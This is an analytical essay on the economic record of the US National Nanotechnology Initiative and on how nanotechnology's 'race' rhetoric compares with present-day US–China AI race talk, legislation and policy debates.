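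The size of the American "nano-economy" depends mainly on whether the count includes chips. The Parnin Group started with products such as nanotubes, etching tools and mRNA vaccines, then estimated the revenue of the companies behind them, but it left out many large companies for which nanotechnology was only part of the business. Including semiconductors, on the grounds that every competitive chip had nanoscale features by 2022, roughly quadrupled the total. In the survey, too, makers of semiconductors and other electronic components did 78 percent of the research by value. More than half of the survey's total rests on adjustments for companies that did not answer, so the exact amount is uncertain.

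### Revenue is not a rate of return

The National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025) compares about $40 billion in federal investment from 2002 to 2022 with the Parnin Group's two-decade total of nearly $1 trillion in revenue at nanotechnology companies. A reader might conclude that each federal dollar returned $25.

Revenue doesn't measure the return on the NNI's spending. Companies spend most of their revenue on wages, materials and equipment that the economy could have used for something else. They also invested their own money. In the 2022 survey, companies paid for $35.7 billion of nanotechnology research, nearly as much in one year as the NNI had spent in two decades.

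The larger problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without the NNI. Federal agencies funded chemistry and materials science before 2000 and would have continued to fund some of the same laboratories. American companies could also read foreign research. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Lux credited the NNI with setting off a "virtuous cycle" and noted that large American corporations' nanotechnology research spending had risen 557 percent between 2000 and 2007. That comparison cannot separate the program's effect from those of better instruments, foreign competition or the chip industry's own plans. The ratio could also understate the benefits, since it leaves out trained scientists, better health and knowledge that companies in other industries used.

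A sounder estimate would come from comparing researchers who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them, or from tracing products back to particular grants. In 2006 the National Research Council could not trace products this way because agencies did not link their records of inventions, patents and licenses to NNI funding.

### Promised products and actual ones

Roco expected four overlapping generations of products. Passive materials, such as coatings and nanostructured metals, began to appear in 2001. Active devices, such as transistors and targeted drugs, would follow from about 2005, and three-dimensional systems of nanoscale parts from about 2010. Around 2015, engineers would begin to make systems, including molecular machines, in which every molecule had a designed structure and role.

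Passive materials and active devices arrived roughly on schedule, but molecular systems did not become an industry by 2015 or in the decade after. Chemists have built molecular machines, and three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, but the machines are still mostly confined to laboratories. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) lists a sample of small-business awards from 2023 that still includes many coatings, powders and composites, alongside more complex devices such as nanopore sensors.

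Clinton's three examples also had mixed results, with data storage coming closest to its goal. Six two-terabyte memory cards take up about a cubic centimeter and could hold the text of the Library of Congress's books, commonly estimated at 10 terabytes, but not its films and recordings. Single carbon nanotubes are more than ten times as strong as steel, but cables made of many tubes are far weaker because the tubes slide past one another. Doctors still cannot routinely find tumors of only a few cells. Clinton had allowed 20 years or more for some of these goals, so missing them by 2026 does not prove they are impossible.

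Four products that advocates often cite show how hard it is to assign credit:

- **Vaccines.** Lipid nanoparticles are particles of fatty molecules that protect the RNA in mRNA vaccines and carry it into cells. In PCAST's *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023), the president's advisers credited them with making COVID-19 vaccines possible. Federal agencies paid for some of the research on RNA and drug delivery. But scientists had worked on fatty drug capsules for decades before the NNI, and Canadian researchers did much of the work on these particles. BARDA's supplemental money, $2.9 billion in 2020 and $1.7 billion in 2021, came after regulators had already approved a drug that used lipid nanoparticles in 2018.
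- **Quantum dots.** These are tiny semiconductor crystals whose color depends on their size, and television makers use them in screens. Researchers in the Soviet Union and at Bell Labs discovered them in the early 1980s, and a group at MIT published a reliable way to make them in 1993. The NNI can take credit for some later improvements but not for the discovery.
- **Batteries.** Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Nanoscale research improved their conductivity, according to the National Academies. A123 Systems, founded in 2001, used MIT research to build batteries with nanoscale particles and received federal grants. It went bankrupt in 2012, and the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it.
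- **Chips.** The industry had planned to keep shrinking transistors long before 2000. In 2022 makers of semiconductors and components paid for almost all of their $28.6 billion in nanotechnology research themselves. Federal money trained many of their engineers and supported early work on materials and instruments, which is a real contribution but one that nobody has priced.

### Venture capital and shared laboratories

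Venture capitalists put billions of dollars into nanotechnology after the dot-com crash. Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing?* reports that the investor Steve Jurvetson compared the coming era with the Industrial Revolution. Lux counted about 1,200 startups in 2004, but they had created only about 6,250 jobs worldwide, roughly five each. That August Nanosys, a prominent Californian startup, withdrew its planned share offering. It survived by selling quantum dots for displays. Cientifica estimated that nanotube makers had built at least twice the capacity they were using.

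The boom faded even though the technology kept improving. Investors usually want their money back within about ten years, but the National Research Council noted that research often takes 20 years or more to reach the market. The Congressional Research Service (2014) cited an estimate that public spending on nanotechnology worldwide fell from $8.3 billion in 2010 to $7.5 billion in 2012, and reported that Britain and several other countries appeared to have ended their centralized programs.

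The NNI's shared laboratories are easier to credit to public money. Most universities and small companies cannot afford electron microscopes and clean rooms alone, so federal agencies paid for sites that outside researchers could use. The NSF had supported a network of five universities since 1994. PCAST reported that by 2022 its successor had 16 main sites, where researchers logged nearly a million hours in a year. Users from outside the network accounted for a quarter of those hours. Universities would have bought some of this equipment anyway, but they probably would have opened less of it to outsiders. The hours show that people wanted the facilities, but they do not measure the value of the work.

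### Whether the leader gained a lasting advantage

PCAST predicted in 1999 that the country leading in nanotechnology would hold a great economic and military advantage for decades. The United States led in highly cited papers and in several patent counts during the NNI's early years, so its record is a partial test of that prediction.

The American research lead did not last. China passed the United States in the number of papers within about a decade. Production also did not reliably follow research. Taiwanese and South Korean companies became the leading manufacturers of the most advanced chips, and Chinese companies came to dominate battery production. In 2026 the National Science and Technology Council described many of the proposed investments as efforts to "renew" American leadership in semiconductors. There would be little need to renew that leadership if leading in nanoscale research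 had secured the industry.

American companies gained a great deal. They lead in chip design, and Moderna made one of the two main mRNA vaccines. Lux estimated the American share of nano-enabled revenue at about 32 percent in 2010, 2012 and 2013. Keeping about a third of a fast-growing total is a good result, but it does not show that the United States was extending its lead. The shares are also weak evidence, because they depend on Lux's method and nobody knows what they would have been without the NNI. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2014 that the revenue and market-share data normally used to judge competitiveness did not exist for nanotechnology.

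The National Academies found in 2025 that the United States no longer led in nanotechnology papers and patents. The same committee argued that the country was still in the early stages of reaping returns on its investments, so a defender of PCAST's prediction could say it is too early to tell. If those returns are arriving now, they are arriving without a U.S. lead in research. The military part of the prediction is harder to judge from public evidence. The Pentagon has more than doubled its annual nanotechnology spending since 2016, which shows that it values the research but doesn't establish that it has an advantage over rivals.

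The record is therefore consistent with the view that good research helps companies that can also raise money, build factories and find customers. It does not support PCAST's stronger claim that leadership in research brings a lasting national advantage.

### The NNI in 2026

The National Science and Technology Council's latest budget supplement, published in April 2026, reports that agencies spent $2.25 billion on nanotechnology in 2024 and an estimated $2.12 billion in 2025. In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.45 billion for 2026, 32 percent less than in 2025. The NSF's share would fall from $404 million to $131 million and that of the National Institutes of Health from $762 million to $459 million, while the Pentagon's would rise from $361 million to $394 million. The 2026 figures are requests, not enacted budgets. The supplement nevertheless describes NNI research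 as fundamental to "unrivalled American leadership" in critical technologies.

The program's legal basis is also unsettled. The 2003 act set spending levels only through 2008, and the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress did not pass later bills to renew it. In 2023 PCAST advised the president to work with Congress to end the act or substantially revise it. It argued that nanotechnology had spread into so many fields that agencies now asked for solutions to particular problems, for which nanotechnology might be one option. PCAST did not consider the program a failure, and it still wanted federal coordination to continue.

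The National Academies opposed ending the act in their 2025 review. They advised Congress to reauthorize the NNI within two years as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure," with a focus on renewing and expanding shared facilities, many of which struggle to pay for maintenance and skilled staff. They also asked for a public map of the country's instruments and laboratories, because no single source lists them. The NNI says it is considering the recommendations. Under the 2026 request, the Department of Energy's spending on nanotechnology infrastructure would rise from $170 million to $173 million, but the NSF's would fall from $25 million to $4 million.

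## How nanotechnology race talk compares with AI race talk

In 2025, two months after asking Congress to cut nanotechnology spending by about a third, the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." PCAST had made a similar case for nanotechnology in 1999, so nanotechnology race talk can look like a precursor to AI race rhetoric.

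The claim that AI race talk echoes nanotechnology race talk could mean that the two resemble each other, that both descend from arguments made during the Cold War and the trade rivalry of the 1980s, or that AI advocates borrowed from the nanotechnology case. Comparing texts is enough to test for resemblance. Showing common descent requires finding older arguments of the same kind that both groups knew and used. Showing borrowing requires a record, such as testimony or a draft, of someone in AI policy taking something from nanotechnology. The evidence is good for resemblance, fair for common descent, and thin for borrowing.

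### Four points of likeness

PCAST promised the leading country an economic and military advantage lasting decades. The introduction to the AI plan, quoted in The Hill, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits." In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the president's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could repeat the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest. The council is cautious about the size of the effect, since the estimates it collected range from about 1 percent of GDP to more than 45 percent.

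Some AI advocates also explain why a lead would last, which PCAST did not. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from an AI news outlet, describes a belief that became popular in Washington under President Biden. It held that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can, would arrive soon and suddenly and give whoever had it first lasting dominance. The closest parallel in nanotechnology is Drexler's assembler. Trump's advisers mostly have a different race in mind, a contest over customers and standards much like the one nanotechnology officials described. David Sacks, until recently the White House "AI czar", said that winning means the world runs on American technology instead of China's.

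Both groups also warned of a rival catching up. Sacks said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that too much regulation could make it lose that lead, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House science committee that the country "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower", according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). A subcommittee of the same committee had heard Smalley's testimony in 1999. But the rivals then were mainly Japan and Europe, both American allies. Two Republican lawmakers, by contrast, talked about China as an enemy, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*.

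Comparisons with Sputnik and Apollo have become more combative. Smalley used Sputnik to talk about attracting young people to science. The AI plan's introduction says America must win the AI race as it won the space race. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an order creating a federal program to use AI in science, compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In a Department of Energy announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared it to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program.

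Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, argued that people invoke the Manhattan Project to borrow the authority of a famous success. The bomb's designers were solving a well-defined problem with physics that scientists already understood, while AI developers work for competing companies with many different aims. Another of the five differences was that no single AI project had funding close to the Manhattan Project's $30 billion in today's money, which is no longer true.

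Governments compared national nanotechnology programs by spending, papers and patents, much as the Council of Economic Advisers compares countries by AI investment, performance and adoption.

### How often journalists described AI as a race

Official documents show that race framing was available to policymakers, but not how common it was. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, tried to measure this in more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the magazine Foreign Affairs and the military news site Defense One. The researchers looked for descriptions of AI as a competition between governments or companies, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They sorted each use by whether it was meant to explain the state of the world, motivate a change or criticize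 the framing itself.

The number of articles with this framing grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used it to explain, although a rising share used it to motivate or criticize. In the United States, those who used it to motivate came most often from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department, and abroad from the French and Russian governments.

*Contending Frames*, a 2021 follow-up by Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, covered more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. Competition was the most common of the four framings studied, ahead of killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush, but it appeared in only 1.3 percent of AI articles in 2020.

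That percentage depends on how the search was defined, as the nanotechnology paper counts did. An article generally had to mention AI within 20 characters of a word such as "rivalry" or "Sputnik", so the search would miss an article that described a race in other words. It also picked up rivalry between companies, and more than a fifth of the matches came from a single press-release service. Both studies end before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and neither counted nanotechnology articles, so they can't show whether race talk is more common for AI than it was for nanotechnology.

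### The case for common descent

Advocates of both nanotechnology and AI cited Cold War events by name, which suggests that their race talk grew out of Cold War rhetoric. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every American politician knows about the space race and could mention it without having learned the habit from anyone.

During the trade rivalry of the 1980s, well before anyone proposed the NNI, American officials were already describing AI as a race with Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which would later fund nanotechnology, started a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers for artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about it in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. Partly in response, the Pentagon's research agency began a program in advanced computing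 and AI that cost about $1 billion over the next decade. AI race talk therefore did not begin with nanotechnology, though nanotechnology may have helped keep the argument in use during the 1990s and 2000s, when AI attracted less political attention.

### Two similar laws

The best place to look for borrowing is in legislation. The US Congress's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), usually dated 2020 after its official title, set up a program much like the one in the 2003 nanotechnology act:

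| | Nanotechnology act of 2003 | AI act of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating office | National Nanotechnology Coordination Office | National AI Initiative Office |
| Interagency committee | National Science and Technology Council | A committee under the same council |
| Outside advisers | An advisory panel, a role the president gave to PCAST | A separate committee appointed by the secretary of commerce |
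| Strategic plan | Every three years | At least every three years |
| End date | None for the program, though spending levels ran only to 2008 | Ten years after enactment |

The two acts are also worded similarly. Both give the coordinating office the same four duties in the same order: supporting the committees, acting as a point of contact, reaching out to the public and promoting use of the results across the government. In both, the point of contact exists "to exchange technical and programmatic information". Under both, the outside advisers also assess whether the program is helping to maintain American leadership.

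Drafters probably worked from a common template, though not necessarily one taken directly from nanotechnology. Congress used much the same structure for quantum research in 2018, and a 1991 law on high-performance computing already had an interagency program with outside advisers. The 2019 bills that preceded the AI act included a coordination office and an external advisory committee, according to the American Institute of Physics summary *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*. Testimony or drafting notes could establish that the sponsors had nanotechnology in mind. Without them, the texts show only a likeness, mostly in administrative provisions that a senator could have copied without reading PCAST's letter.

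In the 2003 act, Congress listed the possible development of artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity" among the societal concerns that the nanotechnology program had to consider.

### What others have learned from the comparison

Writers who compare the two fields directly have mostly focused on subjects other than racing. Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study innovation, drew lessons about responsible development in a commentary for Nature Nanotechnology, which they summarized in The Conversation. Environmental groups protested against nanotechnology in the 2000s, and extremists bombed researchers. Maynard and Dudley credit the field's success partly to the NNI and international bodies, which brought critics, social scientists and members of the public into discussions of risk. They found AI policy much more closed, with the White House consulting chief executives and the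 Senate preferring technical experts.

Maynard co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he knows the subject well but is also judging his own work. Nanotechnology might have escaped a backlash even without this engagement, because consumers rarely noticed it in products.

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer who majored in nanotechnology, argues that the field survived the failure of its popular image, the tiny robot, because the useful work was in chemistry and materials and could continue under other names. This may be harder for AI, because the promise of a thinking machine is in the field's name and in what companies sell. The writer also thinks private investors would react more violently to disappointment than the government agencies that funded nanotechnology. These arguments are about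 hype, investment and public expectations, and would apply equally if only one country were developing AI.

### Where the two fields differ

Governments paid for much of early nanotechnology research, while private companies pay for most AI development. Governments worldwide spent about $3 billion on nanotechnology in 2003, or somewhat over $5 billion in 2026 prices. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Transformer. That is more than twice the 2003 government total, even after inflation, though Microsoft's figure is cumulative. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into new data centers. Public funding for AI is smaller but still large by nanotechnology's standards. Kratsios told Congress that agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission.

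AI companies can raise plenty of private money, so they often use race talk to oppose regulation rather than to ask for research grants. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind China. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site.

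The federal government now also makes this argument. The White House's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set up a task force to challenge state laws that hinder American AI dominance. In a proposal to Congress, the White House (2026) asked lawmakers to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal AI regulator, though states could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection. Nanotechnology advocates, by contrast, had cited foreign competition mainly to ask for funding.

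Military uses are also more prominent in AI race talk than they were for nanotechnology, which officials discussed mostly in commercial terms. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) lists three priority areas for American dominance on the battlefield: AI and autonomy, undersea technology, and space technology.

AI also depends on specialized chips, which governments can restrict. Training and running advanced models takes large numbers of them, and only a few companies can make them. In October 2022 the Biden administration limited China's access to these chips and to the equipment for producing them. The early nanotechnology programs had no comparable bottleneck, since coatings, catalysts and drug capsules need different materials and machines. American officials in 2003 tried to win the nanotechnology race by spending more at home. In the AI race, their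 successors have also tried to slow China down.

AI is also further along than nanotechnology was in the early 2000s. In 2003, Roco expected major nanotechnology applications to be more than five years away. AI systems already write software, handle customer requests and prove theorems. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that AI-related investment alone raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. Claims about AI's importance therefore rest partly on observable results, but the claim that the leader will keep its advantage is still a forecast.

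### Whether AI scorecards repeat the old faults

Counts of AI papers and patents have the same problems as the nanotechnology counts. For example, someone must decide whether a biology paper that uses machine learning is an AI paper.

AI spending is also hard to compare across countries. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 exceeded $470 billion in the United States, against roughly $50 billion in the European Union. A different definition of AI investment would not close a gap that large, but private investment is a poor measure of spending in China, where the state is a major investor. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, at a time when his company was seeking Pentagon contracts.

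Computing power is an input, like a nanotechnology budget, although it looks like a more objective measure. A count of chips does not show how well developers use them. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that they were competing on efficiency and adoption instead. A rival with fewer chips may therefore be closer than it appears.

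Researchers can compare countries' progress better in AI than they could in nanotechnology, because they can give an American and a Chinese model the same programming tasks or mathematics problems. Nanotechnology had no equivalent test, since no single task could rank a stain-resistant fabric, a cancer drug and a memory chip. Researchers can also express a lead in AI as time, by working out how long ago the leader's models reached the follower's present score.

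These tests can still mislead. Developers may train models on similar questions, scores may not carry over to ordinary work, and companies keep some of their best models private. A lead measured in months also doesn't show that the leader will gain a lasting advantage. If China could match today's American models in six to nine months, the United States would have to keep advancing to stay ahead, unless an early lead in AI speeds up later research enough to widen the gap.

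### The arguments over race framing

One argument against race framing is that the race is partly imaginary. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

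The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* gives older examples. In the late 1950s American experts believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four and the American total at about forty. The Manhattan Project's scientists feared a German bomb, although Hitler had decided against a crash program in June 1942. The article acknowledges that the scientists were right to act on what they knew, so the second example is more an argument for better intelligence than for ignoring rivals.

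The other argument is that race talk does harm even when the rivalry is real. CSET's researchers warned that belief in an arms race could lead governments to neglect safety and make cooperation harder. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American plan's opening line had made it difficult for people in China to argue for safeguards. That effect fits the logic of a race, in which each side cuts precautions because it expects the other to. But one participant's remark is weak evidence, and the CSET studies measured language, not its effect on safety.

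Defenders of AI race talk answer that the rivalry exists regardless of what people call it. In the opinion article *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), Representative Brian Babin, chairman of the House science committee, argued that American leadership is not guaranteed and depends on smart policy rather than government control. Chinese intentions are also less reassuring than the AI+ plan alone suggests. Executives at DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a government can change its plans quickly if one of these companies succeeds. Even a short lead in military AI could matter if a conflict began during it.

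The defenders' case is strongest for defense spending and for tracking China's capabilities. It is weaker against safety rules, because one rule might shorten a nine-month lead by a week and another by six months, and a general warning about China gives no way to tell which. Rivals can also cooperate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. At about the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.
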